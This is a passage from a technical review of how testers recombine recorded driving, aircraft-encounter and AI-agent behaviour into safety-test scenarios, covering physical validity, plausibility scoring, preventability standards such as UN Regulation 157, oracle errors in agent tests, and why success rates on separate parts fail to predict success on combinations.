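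The inserted acceleration leaves the cut-in exactly as recorded. However, the car under test gains almost 19 meters on the other car during those 2.5 seconds, so the other car has to be 38.75 meters ahead when it stops braking. The insertion also changes the other driver's behavior. Instead of braking hard and immediately swerving out of a slowing lane, which is plausible, the driver brakes hard, speeds up again for 2.5 seconds and then changes lanes, and the acceleration doesn't come from anyone's recorded driving.

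The slower versions also no longer reflect the driver's judgment. The recorded driver chose to move into a 20-meter gap while the car behind was closing at 5 m/s, and the log doesn't show whether the driver would have taken the same gap at twice the closing speed.

A cleaner solution is to look for a cut-in that already starts at about 36 km/h. The recordings then need no altering, but a single log will rarely provide a very large number of combinations this way. The log imagined earlier gave 60,000 combinations. If only 4 of its 40 cut-ins match any given braking car, 6,000 remain, and fewer still if the tester also wants the gap and the lane width to match.

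### Moving an encounter to another road

*Multi-Vehicle Interaction Scenarios Generation with Interpretable Traffic Primitives and Gaussian Process Regression* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2019) describes a generator that takes one recorded encounter between two cars and produces many versions of it for a different road.

First, the sticky hidden Markov model from the previous section divides the encounter into primitives. The generator keeps the changepoints, the positions where one primitive ends and the next begins. In one example, a car slows to a stop at an intersection where another car is waiting. The changepoints mark where the first car stops and where one of the cars starts moving again.

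The second step fits the changepoints to the new road. The tester chooses where each path should start and end. The program rotates the recorded path to point in the new direction, shifts it to the new starting point and scales it by

s = (distance from start to end on the new road) / (distance from start to end in the recording)

Scaling a path preserves its shape but changes the motion along it. If the tester stretches a 60-meter path to 90 meters and keeps the timing, every speed and acceleration rises by half. A car that approached at 10 m/s and braked at 4 m/s² now approaches at 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s².

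Next, a path planner called RRT*-Connect links the points. It grows two branching trees of randomly chosen positions, one from each end, and discards positions that would cause a collision. When the trees meet, they form a path, and the planner keeps searching for better ones. Because the positions are random, repeated runs give similar but not identical paths.

Finally, a Gaussian process smooths the path and generates variants. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Its covariance function determines how strongly the curve's height at one point x depends on its height at another point x′:

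K(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2l²))

Here σ controls how far the variants spread out, and l controls how smooth they are. The study set σ to 10 and l to 100 on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 units. The correlation is then 0.61 between points 100 units apart and 0.01 between points 300 units apart. The variants therefore bend gently instead of jittering from point to point.

Zhang, Wang and Zhao demonstrated the extraction on three encounters from a database of more than 10,000. They generated 50 variants of each, along with comparison variants that left out the changepoints. In the intersection example, the car still slowed and stopped in the variants with changepoints, but it didn't stop in those without them. This is good evidence that the changepoints carry important information about an interaction. But the researchers scored the variants only on how closely the distance between the two cars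 and the difference in their speeds resembled those in the recording. In one example the generated cars came closer together than the recorded ones, which they attribute to the different road. A small change like this barely affects a similarity score but could determine whether the cars crash.

The study did not test a driving system. Zhang, Wang and Zhao mention simulating human drivers' behavior as future work. The generator works from one encounter at a time, so it never combines primitives from different encounters. The study shows that testers can move and vary a recorded interaction while roughly keeping its pattern, but this is not enough to establish the second premise.

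### Sampling encounters between aircraft

Aviation has used model sampling for much longer. Regulators require evidence that collision avoidance systems work. One such system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. Dangerous encounters are too rare to supply millions of tests, so engineers fit a statistical model to radar records and draw artificial encounters from it.

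*Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes such a model, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The team searched nine months of data from more than 120 radar sensors for pairs of aircraft that had come close enough for a collision avoidance system to become involved. They removed formation flights and parallel runway approaches, where pilots fly close together on purpose. The model covers encounters in which both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is probably in contact with air traffic control. The team calls these encounters "correlated" because a controller's instructions can make the two aircraft's movements depend on each other.

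Sixteen variables describe an encounter. Two, the altitude layer and the class of airspace, describe where it happens. Four give the geometry at closest approach: the horizontal distance, the vertical distance, the angle between the headings and the direction of the second aircraft as seen from the first. The remaining ten give the category, initial airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate of each of the two aircraft.

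If the team had sampled each variable independently, they would have produced unrealistic flights, such as aircraft climbing very fast while turning very fast. They used a Bayesian network instead, in which arrows between variables show which ones directly depend on which others. The program draws the altitude layer first and then draws the airspace class from the frequencies recorded in that layer. In the lowest layer, the radar data had 22,504 encounters in class B airspace, 14,720 in class C, 19,628 in class D and 141,108 elsewhere. The program adds 1 to every count, so the probability of class B is

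22,505 / (22,505 + 14,721 + 19,629 + 141,109) = 0.1137

The added 1 has little effect here, but it gives every combination in the model's tables some chance of occurring, including those with a count of zero. The model can therefore generate combinations that the radar never recorded.

A second network advances the encounter one second at a time. It draws each aircraft's next turn rate and vertical rate from probabilities that depend on the current state, so an aircraft can maneuver several times in one encounter. Earlier models allowed only one turn and one change of vertical rate.

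The team had to decide which dependencies to keep. A companion article, *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008), compares three networks for a related model of aircraft that receive no air traffic control services. A network with no arrows, meaning no dependencies, needs only 16 numbers but loses every correlation. A network with every possible arrow needs 7,651,840 according to the article's diagram, or hundreds of thousands according to its text, which is too many to estimate from the radar data. The network that scored best against the data needs 9,296. In it, for example, the next turn rate depends on the current turn rate, the next vertical rate, the altitude layer and the airspace class. Once those four are known, the model treats variables not linked to the next turn rate by an arrow as unrelated to it.

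After sampling, the program simulates each flight separately, then combines them in the same airspace by rotating and shifting the paths until the two aircraft have the sampled distances and angles at their closest approach. This is relocation without the scaling, so the aircraft keep their speeds.

A tester who fixes one aircraft's flight, for example to study a particular departure route, must account for that flight when drawing the other aircraft. If aircraft mostly meet others flying at similar speeds, fixing a slow aircraft should make a slow intruder more likely. One solution in the report by Kochenderfer and colleagues is to generate samples until the first aircraft's values match the chosen flight, discarding those that don't. The same problem arises when testers recombine driving primitives. Choosing one participant changes which others are likely to be nearby, and drawing the others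 at random from the whole library doesn't account for this.

Kochenderfer and colleagues checked the generated encounters on features that were not variables in the model. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of the recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 generated ones. In 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the generated ones, the aircraft closed so slowly that they were already near each other 40 seconds before the closest approach. Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce with 10,000 samples. The difference in altitude crossings is small in practical terms, but the model generates slow-closing encounters, which are known to make TCAS less effective, about 1.6 times as often as they occur in the recordings.

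Engineers typically run each encounter from these models with and without the collision avoidance system and compare how often the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. MIT Lincoln Laboratory generated 500,000 encounters from the correlated model to test version 7.1 of TCAS. It also used its model of aircraft outside air traffic control to study how wide a field of view the Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft, would need to detect other traffic. Engineers adapted the correlated model to European radar data and used it to compare TCAS with a newer system, ACAS Xa. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

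This is the strongest evidence that testers can build useful scenarios by statistically combining behavior from logs, but it comes from a favorable setting. An encounter involves two aircraft for about a minute, and sixteen variables can describe it fairly well. City traffic has more participants and less open space.

The encounter model also leaves sensor errors and pilot responses to other models. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that tests based on large sets of encounters have paid too little attention to sensor errors and to differences in how pilots perform. Londner and Moss warn in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that simulations may underestimate the risk of collision if simulated pilots respond to advisories in the same way in every encounter. A test that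 depends on how a person reacts therefore needs a realistic model of that reaction as well as a realistic flight path.

### Participants that replay and participants that react

A replayed participant follows its recording whatever the system under test does. This works as long as the system drives much as the recorded human did. Suppose the human drove at 15 m/s with another car 15 meters behind at the same speed. The system under test takes the human's place and brakes at 3 m/s² where the human kept going. The replayed car continues at 15 m/s and hits the system's car about 3.2 seconds later. Almost any real driver would have slowed down, so the tester has recorded a collision that the replay caused.

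The opposite error is harder to notice. If the system reaches the site of a recorded cut-in two seconds later than the human did, it is 30 meters further back at that speed. The replayed car then changes lanes far ahead of it, and the system passes the test without facing a real cut-in.

A trigger solves the timing problem by starting a behavior when a condition is met. Fremont describes a Scenic behavior in which a parked car waits until the car under test is within 15 meters and then drives off, so the encounter happens even if the car under test arrives late. But a trigger controls only when the behavior starts, and a recorded path played from that moment still doesn't respond to what the car under test does.

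Fully reactive participants choose each action from the current situation. In Scenic, a behavior can read every object's position and speed at each time step, so a tester can program a simulated driver to follow the lane but brake whenever anything comes within 5 meters. Such rules are easy to inspect, but no driver in the log follows them exactly. A tester can instead train the simulated driver on many recordings.

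In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) used a simulator called ProSim, in which a neural network trained on traffic data drives the other cars. They point out that most recorded driving contains little interaction, so replaying more of it would not help much. Their test ran in a closed loop, so at every step the planner under test and the simulated driver both received the current positions of all the cars and updated their plans. The tester controlled the simulated driver only by giving it a destination, and the network worked out how to get there.

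Mondelli and colleagues tested a planner that assumed other cars would stay in their lanes at constant speed. They had it change lanes on a highway with one other car nearby, which started in front, to the front right or behind. For each starting position, they ran 75 tests with destinations spread across the available road and another 75 in which a search algorithm used earlier results to look for dangerous destinations.

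| Other car's starting position | Collisions, destinations spread out | Collisions, destinations found by search |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
| Front right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

When the other car started ahead, the search found that if that car braked, the planner would probably run into the back of it. When the other car started behind, the danger was that it would overtake and move into the lane the planner was entering. A replayed car could not have adjusted its overtaking to the planner's actions.

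Reactive participants solve the problem of replay, but their behavior comes from a model instead of the log. Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover drunk, distracted or panicking drivers, and that simulators trained on data are poor at producing behavior outside that data. Simulated drivers' reactions can also hide failures of the car under test. If every simulated driver brakes promptly when the car pulls out too soon, its mistakes will cause fewer crashes in the simulator than on a road where some drivers are looking at their phones.

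Generating the dangerous car's motion and the other car's response at the same time can also cause problems. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show two that can occur in a cut-in. The program may move the dangerous car away to keep the other car safe, which cancels the cut-in. Or it may keep adjusting the dangerous car's motion to the other car's response. In one example, the dangerous car cut in and braked to a standstill, which was much more extreme than the specified event. Their solution is to plan the cut-in against a car that hasn't reacted yet, keep that plan fixed, and then generate the response.

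### Language models that draft the structure

In several projects from 2026, a language model writes a first draft of which events belong in a scenario and in what order, and other programs turn that draft into exact movements.

Zeng and colleagues have a language model turn a plain-language description into a draft specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. Each clause names the car it may move and the cars it may take into account. A program checks the specification and returns any errors for the language model to repair. A solver then changes an existing scene as little as possible to satisfy the specification, and a final check accepts or rejects the result. That scene can come from a generative model or from a recording in which a planner drives the car under test. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16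 types of pre-crash situation that the researchers could express in their public data. Dividing the work this way makes sense because the language model never has to calculate a trajectory, and mistakes in the formal structure show up before any simulation.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help rebuild near-accidents from real collision reports as Scenic programs. A program can specify ranges for details such as a car's speed or how hard it brakes, so one report leads to many concrete scenarios. The scenarios stay connected to real events, but a written report preserves much less of the movement than a log does.

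*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a method that departs further from recorded behavior. A language model running on a laptop writes scenarios as structured text from descriptions of the system, its requirements and its environment. A second model criticizes each draft, and a simulator runs the revised version. The results determine whether the next scenario resembles the last one or explores something new. This process can produce combinations that nobody has recorded. But the language model chooses what to combine based on its training and instructions rather than counts in a log, so the resulting test suite contains no information about how often such combinations occur.

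Researchers have also mined adversarial tactics from real conversations with chatbots and recombined them to test models. Joining pieces of ordinary conversations with agents raises much the same difficulties as joining pieces of driving. In the payment example, a tester might take the waiver of confirmation from one user's conversation and the contact list with two matching names from another. The names, amounts and references to earlier messages then have to agree, just as the speeds had to agree in the cut-in. If the recorded user wrote "the same account as last time", the tester has to add an earlier payment to the history or rewrite the message. The tester can avoid these repairs by having a language model play the user, but the test then loses the recorded wording.

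## What makes a recombined scenario valid

The third premise is that the joined pieces make a valid test, meaning that the scenario could happen, its participants behave plausibly, and a safe response exists. Writers on scenario generation often use a single word, such as "realistic", for all three conditions. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the ten earlier surveys they drew on all found validation a major challenge, because the field has no standard measures of scenario quality.

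A scenario can meet any two of the conditions and fail the third. The spliced cut-in from the previous section is plausible driving, since people often brake and then change lanes, and it gives the car under test three seconds to respond. But it is physically impossible because the other car gains 5 m/s in a tenth of a second.

The yielding driver described earlier is no longer plausible once the tester removes the other car. The driver can still stop, and a car behind can stop too, but real drivers rarely yield when no one is there.

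In a third case, a child runs out from between parked cars 5 meters in front of a car traveling at 50 km/h, while a truck fills the oncoming lane. Children do run into roads, and the scenario is physically possible. But even a computer-driven car that brakes almost at once needs about 21 meters to stop from that speed, so the tester learns little from the crash.

### Why real pieces can make an unreal whole

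A log often records what a person did but not why. Suppose one log shows a driver taking a bend at 90 km/h in July, and another shows the same bend covered in ice in January. Both recordings are real, but the driver chose that speed because the road was dry. If the log holds only positions and speeds, a program has no basis for ruling out a scenario that combines that speed with the icy road.

Physical limits can also apply to the pieces in combination. A car can brake at 6 m/s² or corner at 6 m/s², but to do both at once its tires must supply about 8.5 m/s², which is close to the limit on dry asphalt and beyond it on most wet roads.

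The problem grows quickly with the number of pieces, because every pair has to fit. Five pieces form ten pairs. If each pair fits 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten fit only about 35% of the time.

### Checking that a scenario could happen

Testers can exclude some combinations before building anything. A constraint such as "no snow above 15°C" or "no refund without a purchase" removes every scenario that contains the forbidden pair. Constraints take little effort to write, but they depend on the writer knowing what can actually happen. For example, "no pedestrians on highways" would wrongly exclude a driver who walks along the shoulder after their car breaks down.

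Other checks can run only on the finished movement. A program can compute the speed, acceleration and turning rate between consecutive samples and reject values that no vehicle could reach. It has to repeat these checks after every relocation. A car that takes a bend with a 50-meter radius at 15 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 4.5 m/s². At the same speed, a bend with a 20-meter radius requires 11.25 m/s², and the car would slide off the road. Zhou and colleagues warn that scenarios written by language models can read well and still contain movements that break these limits.

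Zeng and colleagues' generator edits existing traffic scenes, and it can change a vehicle's motion only within bounds on acceleration, speed, turning rate, sideways acceleration and path curvature. On one of their two data platforms, a separate program then checks whether the result is drivable on the map.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of road geometry is the state of the database. In the payment example, both contacts have to exist, the invoice has to predate the request, and the balance has to cover the payment. A tester can check much of this by running the recorded tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and confirming that each one returns the result the rest of the conversation depends on. This check catches a missing account, but not a user message that thanks the agent for something it never did.

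### Scoring participants against recorded driving

Plausibility is harder to check because no physical law separates odd driving from normal driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that simple rule-based driver models reproduce some overall traffic patterns but miss much of the variety among individual drivers. Researchers therefore train simulated road users on driving logs and score them against driving held out of training.

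The best-known benchmark of this kind is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the robotaxi company Waymo launched in 2023. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The scoring program compares these simulated futures with what actually happened, using three groups of measures:

- movement, which covers speed, acceleration and their turning equivalents
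- interaction, which covers the distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision
- the map, which covers the distance to the road edge and whether anyone leaves the road (later versions add red-light violations)

For each measure, the program sorts the simulated values into bins and finds what share of them landed in the same bin as the recorded value. In simplified form, the score for one scene is

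score = Σ wₘ exp(average of log pₘ)

where pₘ is that share for measure m, the average runs over road users and moments, and the weights wₘ add up to 1. The program then averages the scores over all scenes. Leading entries in 2025 scored about 0.785, with only tiny differences between them. This doesn't mean that they were 78.5% realistic. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because people in the same situation do different things and the simulated values should therefore spread over several bins.

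A high average is also weak evidence that a simulator produces rare events at the right rate. Safety testers care whether it produces too few crashes or too many, but either error can leave the score almost unchanged. Suppose that collisions make up a quarter of the score, and that a real road user has one chance in ten million of crashing in any eight-second stretch. A simulator that never produces a crash loses almost nothing, and one that produces a crash every thousand stretches, which is 10,000 times too many, loses only about 0.00025.

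The challenge scores each simulation by comparing it with a recorded future, which a recombined scene does not have. The score can therefore help validate the model that drives the participants, but not the scene in which the tester has placed them.

Testers can still compare the overall distributions of generated and logged driving. Zeng and colleagues pool the accelerations of all generated vehicles and measure their Wasserstein distance from the logged ones, which is the average amount by which one set of values must shift to match the other. Two halves of the logs differed by 0.15 m/s² on one platform and 0.10 m/s² on the other, so a distance of that size is noise. However, pooling can't detect when two drivers' braking has been swapped, so that one brakes for no reason and the other fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the pooled values stay the same.

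### What counts as a safe response

UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires that an active automated lane-keeping system not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Logs help show what is foreseeable, because they record behavior that has actually happened. To judge what is preventable, the regulation uses the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver, and it offers two driver models as guidance.

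The first model avoids crashes only by braking. In a cut-in, the simulated driver starts to assess the risk when the center of the other car has moved more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds. Braking begins 0.75 seconds later and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach full force, which is 0.774 g or about 7.6 m/s². If the other car holds its speed, simple mechanics gives the gap that this driver needs at the start of the assessment:

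gap = 1.75v − 0.06a + (v − 0.3a)² / (2a)

Here v is the closing speed in m/s and a is 7.6 m/s². The formula holds for closing speeds above about 2.3 m/s.

At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the driver needs a gap of 8.8 meters to avoid a crash. The recorded cut-in in the previous section's example left at least 15 meters up to the 30 cm mark, so a crash was preventable. When the tester lowered the other car's speed to remove the jump, the closing speed rose to 10 m/s and the required gap rose to 21 meters. The car started only 20 meters ahead, so by this standard the crash was no longer preventable.

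Regulation 157 also has a formula for cut-ins, which resembles the European Commission's but allows an extra tenth of a second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid a crash if the time to collision exceeds 1.18 seconds, while the Commission's threshold is 1.08 seconds. If the tester's scenario leaves 1.1 seconds, a crash breaks only the Commission's rule.

The careful driver is a minimum standard for the system's performance. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that count as unpreventable for a human, and requires a system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The driver models may also brake too late. When researchers applied both models to 38 near-crashes recorded during ordinary driving, one model generally braked later than the human drivers had, so a tester who relies on it may excuse a crash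 that real people avoided.

Zeng and colleagues instead count a scenario as valid if any safe trajectory exists for the car under test. The car must keep to its original motion until 0.6 seconds after the danger becomes observable. From then on, it needs a path that stays on the road and avoids every collision except being struck from behind. The researchers computed these paths with full knowledge of what the dangerous vehicle would do next, which gives the car an unfair advantage. They therefore repeated the check with a car that only brakes in its lane, and it avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios in their main comparison.

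Both standards assess the response only from the moment the danger appears, which leaves out defensive driving. For example, a car traveling at 50 km/h can't avoid the child between the parked cars however it responds, but a car that had already slowed to 20 km/h would need about 4.5 meters to stop and would miss the child. Regulation 157 does require anticipatory behavior around pedestrians and vehicles cutting in. A tester who discards the scenario as unpreventable therefore loses a fair test of whether the system slows down near parked cars.

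UN rules adopted or drafted in 2026 still use human driving as the benchmark but don't settle how to apply it. UN News reported in June that the new regulation for fully automated driving requires systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives a similar standard for the draft global technical regulation but adds the word "careful".

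In May, the UK proposed that manufacturers should explain how they apply this benchmark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could use a reference driver or a behavior-based approach, but would have to account for national differences. The guidance was still a draft in September, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a vote expected in March. For now, two manufacturers could reasonably disagree about whether the same recombined scenario is preventable. The figures above come from the 2023 text of Regulation 157, which may have changed since, as the Council of the EU listed it among the regulations up for amendment in June.

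### Generators that trade difficulty against plausibility

A generator that only imitates the log will produce very few crashes. Recent methods try to produce more while avoiding the absurd traffic that results from looking only for crashes. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called CRAG, which starts with a network that predicts normal driving. When another vehicle comes near a risky position, CRAG makes up to 30 small adjustments to the network so that the vehicle moves toward a chosen type of crash. The small steps are meant to keep the motion close to normal driving.

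The crashes in the study's data are synthetic, although its title suggests otherwise. For the highway tests, Lu and colleagues recombined traffic from a German data set, pairing cars that had just changed lanes with vehicles recorded nearby at other times. They produced 7,000 risky states for each of three crash types, then ran 1,000 highway simulations per type with CRAG and with a baseline that always picks the riskiest of the network's usual predictions.

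| Crash type sought | Runs with any crash, baseline | Runs with any crash, CRAG | Runs with the sought crash, baseline | Runs with the sought crash, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sideswipe | 1.7% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| Right sideswipe | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| Front impact | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

CRAG produced far more sideswipes than the baseline but was worse at producing front impacts when requested. At intersections, it did better than the baseline on all three crash types, producing the requested type in 3.5% to 5.9% of runs, compared with 1.0% to 1.4% for the baseline.

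Lu and colleagues measured realism by comparing the vehicles' relative positions in the generated crashes with those in their crash data. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. For right sideswipes, the divergence was 0.3 for sideways position and 3.4 for lengthwise position. A simpler objective made the tests harder but less like the crash data. It raised the overall crash rate from 15.0% to 19.9% and the right-sideswipe divergences to 0.5 and 5.6. The researchers had spliced together the crashes in their data themselves, so a low divergence is weak evidence that such crashes happen. They also don't report whether the car under test could have avoided the generated crashes.

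Zeng and colleagues come closer to testing validity as a whole. Their judges, which share no code with the generator, require a real threat, a collision-free response, and an attacker that stays on the road and clear of third parties. Across 400 attempts at cut-ins and braking lead cars, the generator produced a valid scenario 71% of the time, compared with 57% for a hand-tuned objective that adds up separate terms for danger and safety. Automatically increasing the weight of terms not yet satisfied improved that objective's results on one platform. On the other, its valid rate fell by 7 and 8 percentage points as vehicles hit third parties or left the road more often.

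The valid scenarios are also fairly gentle. The car that only braked in its lane never needed more than 2.0 m/s². Under Regulation 157, a collision risk is imminent only when braking below 5 m/s² can't prevent the crash, so none of the 284 scenarios would qualify. Even so, driving planners trained on data failed more often on these scenarios than on the unedited scenes. The generator's settings determine how hard the car has to brake, and a tester could choose harsher ones.

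Plausibility can also refer to appearance. *OmniSCS* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates camera images along with the motion. Its objective combines a term that makes the traffic more dangerous with others that preserve the look of the scene. It improved on earlier methods by 11.5% to 17.4% on a standard measure of image quality across three data sets. Image quality matters for systems that drive from camera images, which could otherwise fail because of a blurred truck, but it doesn't ensure that the simulated drivers behave realistically.

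### Faulty tasks and oracles for agents

An agent can nearly always stop and ask, which is a safe response that a car lacks. When an agent scenario fails the third condition, the reason is therefore usually that the oracle marks a safe action as wrong.

Some tasks are contradictory. Suppose a company's policy requires confirmation for every payment above $500, and the tester adds a user who has waived confirmation and wants to pay $800. If one check enforces the policy and another penalizes any further question to the user, every possible action fails at least one check.

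Other recombined scenarios are unsolvable. For example, the contractor may have given the new account number only by phone, so the agent can't look it up. An agent that reports the number is missing has behaved well, but an oracle that checks only for a completed transfer will record a failure.

In a third group, reasonable people disagree about the correct answer, as they do about the scope of the user's waiver in the payment example. Such judgments can matter a lot. In the PhoneSafety results described earlier, a looser permission rule alone greatly raised one model's unsafe share.

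Recombination makes these faults more likely because testers often take the expected answer from one of the source logs. If the contractor's account ends in 41 in the source log but 87 in the new contact list, a check based on the old number will flag the correct payment as money sent to a stranger. The results table will show this error the same way it shows a dangerous action by the agent.

Even a fairly accurate oracle can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in 20 of 1,000 tests. The oracle catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 safe runs. The tester sees 67 reported failures, almost three quarters of which are false alarms.

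Searching for failures increases the share of broken tasks. If 2% of generated tasks are broken so that every agent fails them, and the agent fails 1% of the sound ones, a search that keeps only failures will collect about two broken tasks for every sound task the agent failed.

Testers can catch many of these faults with scripted runs before they test any agent. The oracle should accept a script that handles the task safely and reject one that makes the dangerous mistake. Testers can also run a script that does nothing to check whether the oracle accepts inaction where the task calls for action. For disputed tasks, two people can independently list the acceptable outcomes. If they disagree, the tester can accept both answers or leave the task out of the safety score.

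### When filters remove the cases that matter

A plausibility filter rejects behavior that differs too much from the log, and dangerous behavior usually differs from it. Dong and colleagues put high-risk situations at only 1% of driving data. In the worst case, even a filter that discards only the least typical 1% of recorded behavior removes every high-risk situation.

Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem in their generator. They first tried to steer the traffic model while it was producing a scene, but each further step pulled the edited vehicles back toward normal driving, so they now edit the finished scene. Their limits on possible motion also exclude some real behavior, because the program caps pedestrians at 3.5 m/s (12.6 km/h) and many adults can sprint faster than that.

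Filtering for a safe response can also distort the mix of scenarios. Across the full sets of cases, attempts at lead-car braking scenarios succeeded 56% to 80% of the time, but attempts at turning scenarios succeeded 13% of the time on one platform and at most 2% on the other. If a tester starts with equal numbers of each type and keeps only the valid ones, braking scenarios will dominate the suite, regardless of how often each type occurs on real roads.

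One option is to judge how plausible a behavior is given its cause. Stopping dead on a highway is extremely unusual overall but ordinary when a mattress is lying in the lane, so adding the mattress to the scenario makes the stop plausible. But logs often leave out the cause, so the tester has to imagine one or take it from accident reports.

Another way to keep a recombined scenario valid is to allow one unusual event and keep everything else normal. Zeng and colleagues do roughly this by making the smallest change that creates the danger. This approach works well for a single reckless driver, but it will miss crashes in which two people do something unusual at once.

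Testers can also keep implausible scenarios and label them. They should remove impossible scenarios, since no system will ever face them. Scenarios that are possible but implausible can go into a separate suite, where testers investigate failures but don't count them toward an estimated failure rate. They can keep unpreventable crashes too if the oracle scores how much the system reduced the impact speed. This takes human time, and a generator can produce implausible scenarios much faster than people can review them.

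The most convincing safeguard is to run the filter on real crashes and near-crashes that weren't used to build it. If it rejects 30 out of 100 events that actually happened, its threshold is too strict, even if its other decisions look sensible. The synthetic crashes in Lu and colleagues' data can't be used for this check because they never happened.

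## Whether results on the parts predict the result on the whole

Recombining behaviors is useful only if there are interaction effects, where a system handles each behavior alone but fails on the combination. If results on single behaviors predicted the results on every combination, testers could test braking cars, cut-ins and pedestrians separately and calculate the rest.

Take the payment agent again. Suppose it acts safely in 98% of runs when the only difficulty is the outdated account number, in 97% when it is the two matching names, and in 99% when it is the waived confirmation. If the three difficulties cause failures independently, the agent should get through all of them together with probability

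0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.94

The tester then runs the combination 200 times, and the agent acts safely in 140 runs, or 70%. If the true rate were 94%, the observed rate over 200 runs would rarely differ from it by more than about 4 points, so an interaction must account for most of the 24-point shortfall. In this example, asking the user had protected the agent against the other two mistakes, and the waiver removed that protection.

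Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also give too low a rate for the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which one hidden condition determines whether every attempt in a series succeeds. If the condition holds 10% of the time, each of two steps succeeds 10% of the time when tested alone. Both steps together also succeed 10% of the time, but multiplication predicts 1%. A tester who used that prediction to judge whether an agent could complete a dangerous task would underestimate the risk.

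### Rates measured alone and rates measured together

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this multiplication on language models. They gave the models writing tasks with one to ten extra instructions, such as including a keyword, and coding tasks with one to six style rules. A program checked every instruction. They then compared several methods of predicting how often a model would follow all the instructions at once. The table shows each method's average error, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

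| Basis of the prediction | 5 writing instructions | 10 writing instructions | 3 style rules | 6 style rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of rates for each instruction alone | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Product of rates for each instruction among the others | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Number of instructions only | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Number and identity of the instructions | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

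Multiplying the rates for individual instructions works well when those rates are measured on prompts that also contain the other instructions. This suggests that failures on different instructions are almost independent, and that the simple product is wrong because each instruction is harder to follow alongside others. The most extreme case was a limit on line length in code. When it was the only instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other instructions present, the rates fell to 20% and 2%.

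A tester can measure those second rates only by running combinations, so the better product saves less work than it seems to. Predicting from the number of instructions takes less work, and about 500 samples were enough for a stable prediction on the writing tasks. But these errors are averages, and if one combination in a hundred always failed, the average success rate would fall by only about one point. Harada and colleagues also removed instructions that were hard to combine or likely to conflict. That suits their purpose, but it excludes the pairs most likely to interact. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and those trained to reason before answering did better.

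### Estimating a route from its stretches

For driving, Pomalapally and colleagues developed a more careful calculation than the product. It builds on statistical model checking, which estimates how often a system obeys a rule by running it many times and counting. Normally the tester repeats the whole exercise for every new scenario. Pomalapally and colleagues instead reuse runs on separate stretches of road, in four steps:

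1. Run the car many times on each stretch and store the runs.
2. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a small set of states that records how close the car is to breaking the rule, and work out how each stored run changes that state.
3. Reweight the runs on the second stretch so that they start the way cars actually leave the first.
4. Combine the results, and repeat for the next stretch.

The automaton matters because a car can obey a rule on every stretch of a route and still break it over the whole route. The study's 2-Stop rule, for example, forbids more than one near-stop. A car that nearly stops once on a straight road and again at the next intersection passes both separate tests but fails the combined one.

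Suppose that 80% of cars leave the straight road with no near-stop, 15% with one and 5% with two or more. At the intersection, a car with a clean record breaks the rule 5% of the time, and a car with one near-stop already breaks it 30% of the time. The pass rate for the route is then

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.865

The car passes each stretch alone 95% of the time, so multiplying the two rates would have given a pass rate of 90.25% for both together. The actual rate differs even though the car drives exactly as it did in the separate tests.

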